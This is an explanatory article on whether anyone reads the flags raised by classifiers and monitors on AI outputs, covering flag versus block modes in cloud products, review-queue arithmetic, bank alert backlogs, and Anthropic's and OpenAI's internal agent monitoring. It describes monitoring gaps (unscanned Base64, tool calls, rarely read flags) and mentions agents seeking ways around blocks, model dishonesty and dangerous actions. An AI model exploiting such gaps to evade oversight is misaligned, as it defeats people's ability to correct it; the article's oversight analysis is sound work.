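# Whether anyone reads the flags when AI outputs are logged for later review

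## What does it mean to flag an AI output instead of blocking it?

Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems usually put automated checks around them. Often the check is a classifier, a program that scores text for violence, self-harm, weapons advice or other risks. When the score is high enough, the operator can either block the text before anyone receives it, or let it through with a mark, called a flag, and keep a record in a log for a person to look at later. The list of flagged items waiting for a person is called a review queue.

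Suppose someone asks a bookshop's chatbot for the plot of a crime novel, and the reply recounts a stabbing. A filter checks the reply and detects violence with low confidence. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells one that an operator can set to take no further action. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example of the resulting record, which lists the category as violence, the confidence as low, "detected" as true and the action as "none". The customer receives the reply with no sign that it was flagged. The only trace is the record, which goes back to the operator's software. The stabbing in the novel is harmless, but the same setting would also let through instructions for hurting a real person.

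### From output to response

Such an output must pass through six steps to get a human response, and it can drop out at any of them. The system logs the exchange, and a classifier, a rule or a person flags it. The flagged item then has to get through a second-stage filter, an automated step that discards or ranks flags before people see them. It enters the review queue, a person reads it, and someone acts on it. In some products, the classifier runs first and writes to the log only when it finds something.

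The simplest way for logging to fail is for nobody to turn it on. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that screens prompts and replies and then discards them, unless the customer enables a separate product, Cloud Logging. Google warns that without logging, the flag-only setting yields no useful information. Something similar happened at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), drawing on the company's own risk report, recounts that an internal setting disabled both blocking and logging on the platforms contractors use to give feedback on models. For eleven months, no flagged exchange on those platforms reached any review. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and later scanned them with one of its models. Staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that came neither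 from the company's own teams nor from deliberate attack exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A logged item can also go unflagged because the classifier misses it or never examines it. Model Armor does not decode text disguised in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, and it does not support audio or video. Configuration can also leave content unexamined. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software) can have its own guardrail. Microsoft warns that this guardrail fully overrides the one on the underlying model. If the agent's guardrail does not check tool calls, which are the agent's instructions to other software, they go unscanned.

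Second-stage filters exist because first scans flag more transcripts than people can review. When Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses. That scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. But a filter can discard a true warning, and the human reviewer never learns of it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a misbehaving AI might take, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. A high detection rate at the first scan is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer would see the attack.

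Placing the flagged item in a queue is perhaps the easiest step to leave out. According to Google Cloud, when a customer calls Model Armor directly through its programming interface, the service only detects problems, and the customer's own application has to handle the result. Detect mode at AWS likewise returns its findings to the customer's software. Neither service creates a list that a person must work through. If the customer's developers wrote no code to send flags anywhere, each flag remains an unused field in a data record.

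Someone then has to read the flagged output, and that is far from certain. There can be more flags than reviewers can read, and harm has followed warnings that sat unread in logs.

A person who reads a flag may still get it wrong. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the practice tasks on which its models learn, for flaws that reward cheating. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, and that flawed environments stayed in training longer as a result. Even when a reviewer reads a flag correctly, action can take time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI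 stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

### Flag mode and block mode in current products

In flag mode, the system marks and records a suspicious output but still lets it through. In block mode, the system stops the output or action before it takes effect. The large cloud companies sell both, under names that vary by product. AWS has separate flag settings for text and for agents. The agent setting is part of a tool that became generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the tool intercepts each request an agent makes to other software and compares it with the operator's rules. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to run such a rule without enforcing it.

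| Product | Name of flag mode | Name of block mode | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Detect | Block; or Mask, which replaces personal details with tags | Prompts and replies |
| Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (AWS) | LOG_ONLY | ACTIVE for one policy, ENFORCE for the whole policy engine | An agent's requests to its tools |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Inspect only | Inspect and block | Prompts and replies |
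| Microsoft Foundry (Microsoft) | Annotate | Annotate and block | Prompts and replies; for agents, also tool calls and tool responses |

Blocking is usually the default. Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API* treats an unspecified setting as "inspect and block", and a new policy in AWS's AgentCore is ACTIVE unless its author chooses otherwise, so flag mode is normally a deliberate choice. Microsoft customers who want annotation alone must also apply for modified filtering, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation and support site. Microsoft's Foundry does not offer plain Annotate for agents, whose guardrails are still in preview. AWS, by contrast, lets an operator put any agent policy into LOG_ONLY.

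Products don't separate flagging from blocking as cleanly as the names suggest. In a code sample from Microsoft, the filter blocks content of medium or high severity but labels low-severity content and sends it to the user, so the same filter can do both. AgentCore has one setting for the whole engine and another for each policy, and the engine's setting takes precedence. If the engine is in LOG_ONLY, a policy marked ACTIVE blocks nothing, and an auditor who looked only at the list of policies could easily think otherwise. In Google's block mode, Model Armor returns a verdict, but the service that called it is responsible for stopping the text.

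Blocking an agent's actions doesn't remove the need for a person to review them. Blocking monitors generally stop single actions, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, and agents can and do keep looking for a way around. A person also ought to know that the agent made the attempt. When the classifier that Anthropic built for its testing environments in August 2026 detects an attempt to break out, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Until then, the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

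Automated scanning of transcripts after the fact is called offline monitoring, and AI companies use it widely on the agents they run internally. It can only flag actions, not block them, because the agent has already taken them by the time the transcript is scanned.

### How classifiers err

Whether flagging is a reasonable choice depends a good deal on how often the classifier flags harmless replies and how often it misses harmful ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chatbot replies are harmful, and the classifier flags 50 replies, 15 of which are harmful. The other 35 flags are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The classifier misses the other five harmful replies, so reviewers won't find them in the queue.

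In block mode, this classifier would block 35 harmless replies and 15 harmful ones. In flag mode, all 1,000 replies reach users, including the 20 harmful ones, and 50 wait for a person to review them. Operators can raise the score at which the classifier flags a reply, which usually improves precision and lowers recall.

### Why operators choose to flag

Those 35 users are the most obvious reason. Operators know that people who lose a legitimate answer complain or leave. Google Cloud advises against using its most sensitive setting for general categories such as hate speech and harassment, because of the high risk of blocking harmless content. Some companies accept that risk where the potential harm is serious enough. For its model Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity requests and said its classifiers would continue to block some benign or borderline uses. An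 operator unwilling to block harmless replies can flag instead, but it then delivers the harmful replies too.

Flag mode also lets an operator try out a new classifier, which is the use the cloud companies themselves recommend. In AWS's procedure, the operator picks a provisional threshold, say 0.7, runs the policy in LOG_ONLY on real traffic for days or weeks, and collects the scores. If the operator has examples that people have already labelled as benign or malicious, it can compute precision and recall at each possible threshold and choose one. Without labels, somebody has to sample prompts from the high, middle and low ranges of the scores and classify them by hand. The operator then switches the policy to ACTIVE.

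This is a sound reason to flag, but a trial can make an ineffective policy look ready to enforce. AWS provides a count of the requests whose outcome the policy would have changed. It calls this count the key signal for promotion, because a count that stays at zero means enforcing the policy will not block current traffic. But a policy that misses every attack also has a count of zero. The count measures disruption to customers and does not measure recall, which is why the hand-classified samples matter. The trial also has no automatic end, so a policy stays in LOG_ONLY until someone changes the setting.

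Delay is a third consideration. Microsoft estimates that guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they scan. That hardly matters for a single chatbot reply, but an agent that makes ten tool calls would wait about one to two seconds in total if guardrails scanned the first request, every call and response, and the final answer (22 scans). Flagging avoids this delay only if the scan happens later, as in offline monitoring. In AgentCore, the gateway evaluates LOG_ONLY policies before it returns a response, just as it does ACTIVE ones, so switching from blocking to flagging need not save any time.

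It is less clear whether privacy favors flagging or blocking. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with an automated system that examines whole conversations and shows people only those that look problematic. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, the company argues that this helps limit broader human review. That is a good reason to flag a few sessions rather than have staff read all of them, but it isn't an argument against blocking. If anything, privacy favors blocking, because flagging depends on a stored record. Model Armor can block a message without keeping a copy, but its "Inspect only" mode is useful only if the customer stores at least some details of what it detected.

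Finally, some harms are not apparent from any single message. A user might ask for a dangerous procedure in a dozen innocuous pieces, or an agent might take many small steps that add up to sabotage. Google Cloud acknowledges that Model Armor inspects each prompt and each reply separately, without considering earlier messages, so this type of filter can't block anything until one message is bad enough by itself. A monitor that examines the whole transcript is more likely to detect the pattern, but it has to wait until enough of the transcript exists. Pistillo and colleagues infer from company disclosures that monitors typically review a full conversation within about 30 minutes of its end.

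## What happens when flags arrive faster than people can read them?

How soon a person looks at a flag depends on how many other flags are waiting and how many people are reading them. If flags arrive faster than people can read them, a small team can fall months behind within weeks, even with a fairly accurate classifier.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000,000 interactions a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its classifier has 90% recall, so it flags 90 of the 100. It also has a 1% false positive rate, so it wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless interactions. The review queue therefore receives 10,089 flags a day. Precision is only 0.9%, so a reviewer has to open about 112 flags, on average, to find one real problem.

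Almost all of this work comes from harmless traffic. The classifier would raise 10,000 flags even on a day when nobody did anything harmful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low false positive rate can overwhelm reviewers when most of an agent's actions are benign. In the example, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% would shrink the queue to about 1,090 flags a day. Raising recall to 100% would add only ten flags.

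Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and reads for six hours a day. That makes 72 flags a day, so reading all 10,089 daily flags takes 141 reviewers. To have that many at work every day, including weekends, a company whose staff work five days a week would have to employ about 198, before allowing for holidays. Even then, if one reviewer called in sick, nine flags would go unread that day.

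Now suppose the company has 20 reviewers. They read 1,440 flags a day, a read rate of 14%, and the backlog grows by 8,649 a day. If they read in order of arrival, they find about 13 of the 90 harmful items the classifier catches each day. After 30 days the backlog holds 259,470 flags, and a new flag waits about 180 days to be read. Each further day adds about six days to the wait, so a flag raised after a year would wait about six years.

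The company could easily underestimate this delay. At the end of the 30th day, its reviewers are reading flags from the fifth day, so a manager who checked the age of those flags would find a delay of about 26 days. A flag raised that afternoon faces a wait of 180 days. Any average that covers only flags already read leaves out the backlog.

Alternatively, the company could tell its 20 reviewers to get through everything, which would leave them 43 seconds per flag. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' total time. When V × L exceeds C, either some items go unread or reviewers read each one less carefully. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those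 patents were less valid on average.

### What a filter saves and loses

The usual remedy is a second-stage filter. Suppose the company adds one that removes 95% of the false flags and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. That leaves about 500 false flags and 81 true ones, and nine reviewers can read all 581.

| Arrangement | Flags entering the queue each day | Flags read each day | Harmful items read each day | Backlog after 30 days |
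|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, 141 reviewers | 10,089 | 10,089 | 90 | 0 |
| No filter, 20 reviewers | 10,089 | 1,440 | about 13 | 259,470 |
| Filter, 9 reviewers | 581 | 581 | 81 | 0 |
| Filter, 8 reviewers | 581 | 576 | about 80 | 150 |

As a result, no one ever sees nine of the harmful items the classifier catches each day. The classifier also misses ten, so 19 of the 100 never reach a reviewer.

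With the filter, reviewers read nine fewer harmful items a day than a team of 141 would. They still read 81, up from the 13 that 20 people find when reading in order of arrival, and the filter needs fewer than half as many staff. Few companies would hire 141 reviewers, so the second comparison is probably the fairer one. The filter would also cut the backlog from 259,470 flags to about 14,900. If the company kept all 20 reviewers, they could clear those in two and a half weeks while keeping up with new flags.

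But the 10% loss rate is known only because the example is invented. A real company would have to measure it by having people read a sample of the discarded flags. The filter discards 9,508 flags a day, of which nine are true, or about one in 1,056. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would read for 88 hours, nearly 15 working days, to find one mistake on average. A busy team would understandably skip this check, but then it wouldn't know how many true flags the filter discards.

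### Why waits grow before the team reaches capacity

In the example, nine reviewers can read 648 flags a day, 67 more than arrive. Queues still form because flags arrive unevenly and some take much longer than five minutes to read. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't use that time to read flags that arrive at eleven. When a team has little spare capacity, it clears the queue from each rush slowly, and the next rush often comes before it has finished.

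Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the case of one reviewer:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ (mu) is the number of flags the reviewer can review per hour, λ (lambda) is the number that arrive per hour, and W is the average time in hours from a flag's arrival to the end of its review. At five minutes a flag, μ is 12.

| Flags arriving per hour (λ) | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to finish a flag (W) | Average number of flags waiting or under review |
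|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 11.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 119 |

Going from 11 flags an hour to 11.9 adds 8% to the work and makes the delay ten times as long.

A new flag finds, on average, N flags ahead of it, including the one under review. Each of those flags and the new one take an average of 1/μ hours to review, so W = (N + 1)/μ. The average number of flags present also equals the arrival rate, λ, times the average time each flag stays, W, so N = λW. Substituting this into the first equation gives W = (λW + 1)/μ, which rearranges to W = 1/(μ − λ). Longer waits mean more flags in the queue, which means longer waits, and near full capacity this feedback accounts for most of the wait.

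The derivation assumes that flags arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long, and that the reviewer takes flags in order of arrival and never stops or slows down. W is a long-run average, and a queue very close to capacity takes a long time to settle at it. If λ equals or exceeds μ, as with the 20 reviewers above, the formula does not apply because the queue keeps growing.

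Some of these assumptions overstate the wait. If every review took exactly five minutes, flags would wait half as long for the reviewer to start. Other assumptions understate the wait because they don't account for bursts, such as when one determined attacker sets off hundreds of flags in an hour.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the reviewer never slows down. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as an AI agent's guard sends more actions for review. The guard is the software that decides which actions need approval. In the model, safety is highest when the guard sends only some actions, because a tired reviewer starts approving them without really checking. This result did not involve tests on human reviewers. If it holds in practice, a company that sends more flags to the same people can catch fewer problems, even if they open every flag.

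Several reviewers who share one queue do better than one reviewer alone, because whoever is free takes the next flag. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, applies the formula for this case to human review. The average wait before a review starts is the probability that a new item has to wait, divided by cμ − λ, where c is the number of reviewers. If the example's 581 flags all arrived during the six working hours, the average wait with nine reviewers would be less than four minutes.

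A daily count shows no backlog for this team, but an AI system runs all night. If the flags arrive evenly over 24 hours and all nine reviewers work the same six-hour shift, they find about 436 flags waiting each morning and need more than five hours to catch up. A flag raised just after they leave waits 18 hours.

Besanson argues that human review has failed if the wait for it is longer than the time in which an agent's action can still be undone. In Besanson's example, the system holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes while a manager decides, and refuses it if no decision comes. If the single reviewer above handled these orders and six arrived each hour, the reviewer would be idle half the time, yet under the formula's assumptions about 37% of decisions would come too late. At 11 an hour, about 85% would. These orders are on hold during the wait, but in flag mode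 the action has already gone through, so any harm continues while the flag waits to be read.

Spare capacity also determines how quickly a team recovers from a surge in flags. Suppose an incident adds 500 flags to the filtered queue. Nine reviewers, who together have room for 67 extra flags a day, would need more than a week to clear them, while ten would need less than four days. A company that staffs for the average day would not hire the tenth reviewer, who would look unnecessary most of the time.

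### When traffic keeps growing

So far the example has assumed steady traffic. Naito also considers a workload that grows by a fixed percentage each year. If capacity stays constant and starts at s times the workload, the workload overtakes it after ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm. The nine reviewers start with capacity 1.12 times their workload, so at 30% annual growth they fall behind after about five months.

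At the same growth rate, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the problem by only 2.6 years, and cutting the workload by 95% postpones it by only 11.4 years. The workload can also grow without new users. If conversations get longer and reviewers need ten minutes per flag instead of five, reviewing the filtered queue takes 17 people instead of nine.

Naito's analysis is theoretical and concerns patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit material. A public chatbot is similar in that its reviewers can't control how much people use it, although its operator can limit use. Naito argues that slowing the growth of incoming work does more than a one-off increase in capacity, since work that keeps growing will eventually exceed even doubled capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar approach for AI agents, in which a company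 would set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and track how long items have been waiting. If the load exceeded the limit, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

### Backlogs at Block and Coinbase

Banks and payment companies have dealt with this problem for years, and their regulators have published figures. These companies use software to check customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and raise an alert when it finds one. The check usually happens after the transaction goes through, so an alert is much like a flag from offline monitoring. An analyst reviews the alert and, if the activity still looks suspicious, the company files a suspicious activity report with the US government.

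Block runs Cash App, a service for sending money and buying Bitcoin. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025), Block had a backlog of about 18,000 alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020. The backlog grew by an average of roughly 200 alerts a day, so a fairly modest daily shortfall may be enough to create a very large backlog. The department blamed the backlog partly on Block's failure to predict how Cash App's growth would affect alert volumes and staffing. New monitoring tools also generated more alerts. A company that improves its detection without adding reviewers can expect its backlog to grow too.

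Block's own procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to review it and recommend whether to file a report. The department found that from February 2021 to September 2022, on average, Block began an investigation 70 days after the alert and filed the report 129 days after it. Block filed some reports more than a year after the alert. The department concluded that the delays had allowed potentially illicit activity to continue on Block's platforms. The order does not give the number of analysts, so one can't repeat the capacity calculation for Block.

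Block also had something close to flag mode. When using data from one of its two suppliers, its system raised an alert if a Bitcoin transfer's recipient had more than 1% exposure to wallets connected with terrorism, but blocked the transfer automatically only if that exposure exceeded 10%. Between those thresholds, the system could raise an alert and still let the money through. The department objected that any transfer to such wallets is illegal and that Block had no risk analysis to justify a threshold above zero.

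Block paid a $40 million penalty and agreed to an independent monitor for at least a year. The department credited it with hiring more compliance staff and spending heavily to clear its backlogs. Block told the payments news site PYMNTS that it had not admitted to any of the findings (*Block Fined $40 Million for Cash App's Anti-Money Laundering Failures*). The company also agreed to pay $80 million to 48 state regulators in a separate settlement over its money-laundering controls (CSBS, *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*).

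The earlier case of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how hard it is to catch up. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2023) reported a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by the end of 2021, many of them months old. Monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their level in January 2020, and Coinbase had not foreseen the growth in alerts or hired enough staff to handle it. If alerts grew steadily and in proportion to transactions, they doubled about every five months. Doubling the number of reviewers would then have offset only about five months of growth, compared with 2.6 years in Naito's example.

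Coinbase told the department that it would clear the backlog by the end of February 2022 and brought in more than a thousand outside contractors. In April it reported that the backlog was gone. But its own quality checks had already found serious problems in March, and in May it hired an audit firm to examine the work of three contractors (apparently firms rather than individuals) that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the alerts the auditors sampled failed the audit. One contractor's failure rate was 96% in a sample of 186 alerts of a particular type, and another's was 73% on one type.

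The department traced the errors to poor supervision. Coinbase's training didn't suit such a large workforce, it didn't properly track who attended, and at first it had no way to audit the contractors' own quality control. Coinbase decided to review about 52,000 of the alerts again, roughly half the number in the original backlog. Bad reviews therefore reduce capacity as well as accuracy. If half of all reviews fail and have to be repeated, with the same failure rate, a five-minute review effectively takes ten. Judging by the size of the queue alone, Coinbase seemed to have solved the problem in April 2022.

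The department found that, because of the backlog, Coinbase at first missed possible money laundering, suspected activity related to child sexual abuse material and potential drug trafficking. Coinbase filed some suspicious activity reports more than six months after it first knew of the activity, although the law allows 30 days. It paid a $50 million penalty and committed to spend another $50 million on compliance within two years.

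### How U.S. Bank avoided a backlog

A company can also keep its queue short by limiting the number of alerts. From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank capped its monitoring software's alerts based on how many staff it had, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. For much of that time the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. FinCEN also cites a review of wire transfers in June 2013, when the system raised alerts on more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100.

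U.S. Bank knew its caps excluded transactions it should have reported, because for several years its staff sampled transactions just outside them. These tests regularly showed that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the sample, and in some tests as many as 80%. Staff therefore had to read at most four transactions, on average, to find one that should have been reported, compared with about 1,056 discarded flags for each true one in the invented example. The caps were plainly set wrong, and employees asked for more resources and lower thresholds. Instead, the bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

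When U.S. Bank later re-examined six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports. Its parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and FinCEN required a further $70 million from the bank. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* tells US bank examiners to check that staffing is sufficient and warns against tailoring the volume of alerts solely to existing staff. A small backlog, or none, is therefore reassuring only if one also knows how many alerts the company suppressed and how well its staff reviewed the rest.

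## How many flags do AI companies say their staff read?

Regulators learned how many alerts U.S. Bank suppressed because they could demand the number. For AI systems, outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to publish. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring of the AI agents they use internally. At both, automated monitors scan the agents' work and pass a small part of it to people, roughly 50 items a week at each company based on the published totals.

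These figures cover only agents that the companies' own employees use for tasks such as writing code. Readers can't use them to estimate how often anyone looks at a flagged chat between a customer and Claude or ChatGPT.

### What Anthropic's monitors scan

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. At the time, Anthropic's staff used the model heavily and only a few customers had access to it. Two automated monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, scanned internal traffic. The reply-only monitor examined what the agent wrote, including its "extended thinking", the reasoning it writes before it answers. The prompt-and-reply monitor also examined the material the agent was responding to.

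The monitors examine more of some types of traffic than others. Much of the traffic comes through agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Reply-only | All |
| Other replies with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Reply-only | 5% |
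| Exchanges from the most common scaffolds in which the agent uses a tool to take an action | Prompt-and-reply | 25% |
| Other traffic through Anthropic's programming interface with signs of tool use | Prompt-and-reply | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt-and-reply | A further 0.02% |
| Anything the reply-only monitor flags | Prompt-and-reply | All |

Most sessions contain many actions, so the 25% sample still includes most prompts from the common scaffolds. Coverage is low elsewhere. A rate of 0.2% means one exchange in 500, and 0.02% means one in 5,000.

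In April this system did not cover reinforcement learning, in which models train on practice tasks, or most evaluations. Anthropic ran separate monitors on training and kept logs of all training sessions and most evaluation sessions so that staff could search them later. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August 2026. According to a blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the sampling rates had stayed the same, although Anthropic described the 0.02% sampling as inconsistent. The company had moved the prompt-and-reply monitor to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. About half of the text from agent scaffolds passed through that monitor at some point.

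The number of transcripts that people read had not changed either. It was about 50 a week in both April and August. Over a similar period, Anthropic gave its agents much more responsibility. By the company's count, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

### How 100,000 flags become 50

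In April the reply-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it examined, and the prompt-and-reply monitor flagged 1%. Earlier in the model's internal deployment, the prompt-and-reply monitor had flagged only 0.3%. Anthropic then let that monitor reason in writing before giving a verdict. The newer version also caught more bad behaviour on most of Anthropic's tests, so the extra flags probably include some real problems.

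Anthropic then runs a second-stage filter to remove common kinds of false positive. For the prompt-and-reply monitor, the filter discards 95% of flags. A tool summarises the remaining flags in layers to highlight the most concerning actions. About 30 of these summaries reach a researcher each week.

Anthropic also reports that its researchers read "on the order of 50" transcripts a week. The 30 are summaries from the prompt-and-reply monitor alone, while the 50, apparently an estimate, are transcripts from both monitors that staff read by hand. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the reply-only monitor supplies the other 20 or so. Anthropic doesn't confirm this, and a researcher could also open several transcripts after reading one summary, or none. Adding the two figures to get 80 would be a mistake.

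Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, lists three things the public should be able to track, including how well a company oversees its agents. Pistillo and colleagues draw on it for a total of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand transcripts. If people read 50 of the flagged transcripts, they read one in 2,000, or 0.05%. At that flag rate, there would be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people would read at most about one in a million.

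If the 95% filter applied to all 100,000 flags, it would leave 5,000, and the summarising and ranking afterwards would leave one in every 100 of those for people to read. This estimate is rough because it combines a percentage from April with a total from September and assumes that both monitors' filters work alike. Still, it suggests that a serious flag could easily pass the filter and go unread because the tool ranked other flags above it.

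The published numbers are also not fully consistent. A monitor that flags 1% of traffic should produce ten flags per thousand, but the September figure is one or two. The later figure may count all transcripts, including those that no monitor examined, or the newer monitor may flag less.

The size of a transcript is also unclear. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, so 50 to 100 million transcripts a week would mean about 1,700 to 3,300 per agent. Many of those transcripts must be very short or come from other uses of the models. If researchers mostly read long ones, "one in a million" is too low an estimate of the share of the agents' work they see. But even if the share were a hundred times larger, it would be only one part in 10,000.

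### Whether 50 transcripts are too few

Reading 50 transcripts would take about four hours at five minutes each, the rate used in the earlier example. Agent transcripts probably take longer to read, because staff often give Mythos Preview tasks that last an hour or a day.

On the same assumptions, one reviewer reads 360 flags in a five-day week, so Anthropic would need 278 reviewers to read all 100,000 flags, or 14 to read the 5,000 that might survive the filter. If each transcript took an hour, reading those 5,000 would take 167 reviewers. In its April account of the system, Anthropic gives neither the number of reviewers nor the time they spend on each transcript. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company stops at about 50 because the rest don't merit human review or because the researchers run out of time. U.S. Bank's caps raised the same question, and the bank could answer it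 only by reading samples of what it had excluded.

Anthropic's system found several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took during internal use, along with several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. But flags on two accidental mass deletions of computing jobs never reached a person. Anthropic regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring how the changes affect recall, and it ran only one small seeded test, which covered the prompt-and-reply monitor's filter but not the other filter.

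Anthropic also argues that monitoring can work without catching every harmful act. If a model decided independently, at each of many opportunities, whether to attempt something harmful, the chance of exactly one attempt would be at most about 37%, however inclined the model was to try. The model would therefore be more likely than not to make either no attempt or at least two, and a second attempt would give monitors another chance to catch it. Anthropic excludes cases in which the first attempt changes the model so that it makes no more.

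This argument is reasonable for harm that staff can undo, but it concerns detection, and a person still has to read one of the flags. If Anthropic staff read 50 of its 100,000 flags, picked at random, the chance that they would read at least one of two flagged attempts would be about 0.1%. The argument therefore depends on how well the automated steps rank the flags.

Anthropic's staff also read transcripts beyond the 50 a week. While preparing Mythos Preview, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the AI models that score training and test sessions. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by text search, or by other methods that did not rely on the models' scores.

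Anthropic also carries out one-off reviews. In the review of contractor traffic described earlier, staff read 62 of the 1,197 transcripts that a Claude model had marked as high risk, according to The Next Web. That is about 5%, a hundred times the rate in the weekly monitoring. Anthropic could narrow down those transcripts by their known origin (757 came from its own teams), which is safer than relying on a model's judgment of what matters.

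People also notice problems without any flag. Anthropic's staff usually review the work agents do for them and know the model's common mistakes, such as insecure code and exaggerated research results. Customers sometimes report strange behaviour by clicking a thumbs-down button, sending an email or posting on social media.

When a researcher finds something worrying in a transcript, staff report it on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They are less likely to investigate a rare failure that has no clear path to a major incident. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that it has not evaluated how well these investigations catch a misaligned model. It also doesn't state how many of the 50 weekly transcripts lead to an investigation. A number close to zero could mean that the researchers are reading the wrong transcripts or that the agents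 are behaving well.

### How long a flag waits at Anthropic

Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's August report as stating that reviews "almost always happen within a week" of the transcript, and within a few days when a new model is in early deployment. That is much faster than Block, which took an average of 70 days to begin investigating after an alert.

But the figure covers only the transcripts that somebody reviews. People read about 50 of the 100,000 weekly flags, so time to first read is undefined for the rest. Automated steps dispose of nearly all the unread flags, so they don't form a growing queue as Block's alerts did.

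Pistillo and colleagues also argue that a delay of even a couple of hours could have severe consequences, because agents work so much faster than people. They consider a sudden incident that produces 5,000 flags for people to review. At 50 a week, reviewing them would take nearly two years, and the agents could keep setting off more flags in the meantime. Pistillo and colleagues concede that staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but it is unclear whether they could work fast enough.

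Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how long they take to review a flag and fix the problem behind it. If that time suddenly grew, a government would know that the reviewers were struggling to keep up. Long delays might also tempt a company to let AI agents resolve flags without human review, so the proposal includes a count of flags that no person reviewed. Without that count, a company could shorten its average delay by taking people out of the process.

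### What OpenAI has published

In March 2026, OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents. Tarre (2026) reported the main figures in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The system monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and had access to the agent's reasoning and tool use. It assigned suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level.

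About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, and OpenAI sent these to its safety oversight and security incident teams. Many came from the company's deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims.

A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50. Some were tests, so the number from ordinary work was lower, but OpenAI gave no exact count of the tests. The figures also leave out alerts below moderate severity, so they can't be used to calculate what share of all alerts OpenAI's staff read. People may have looked at most of what the monitor flagged if it raised only a few hundred minor alerts, but very little of it if it raised a million.

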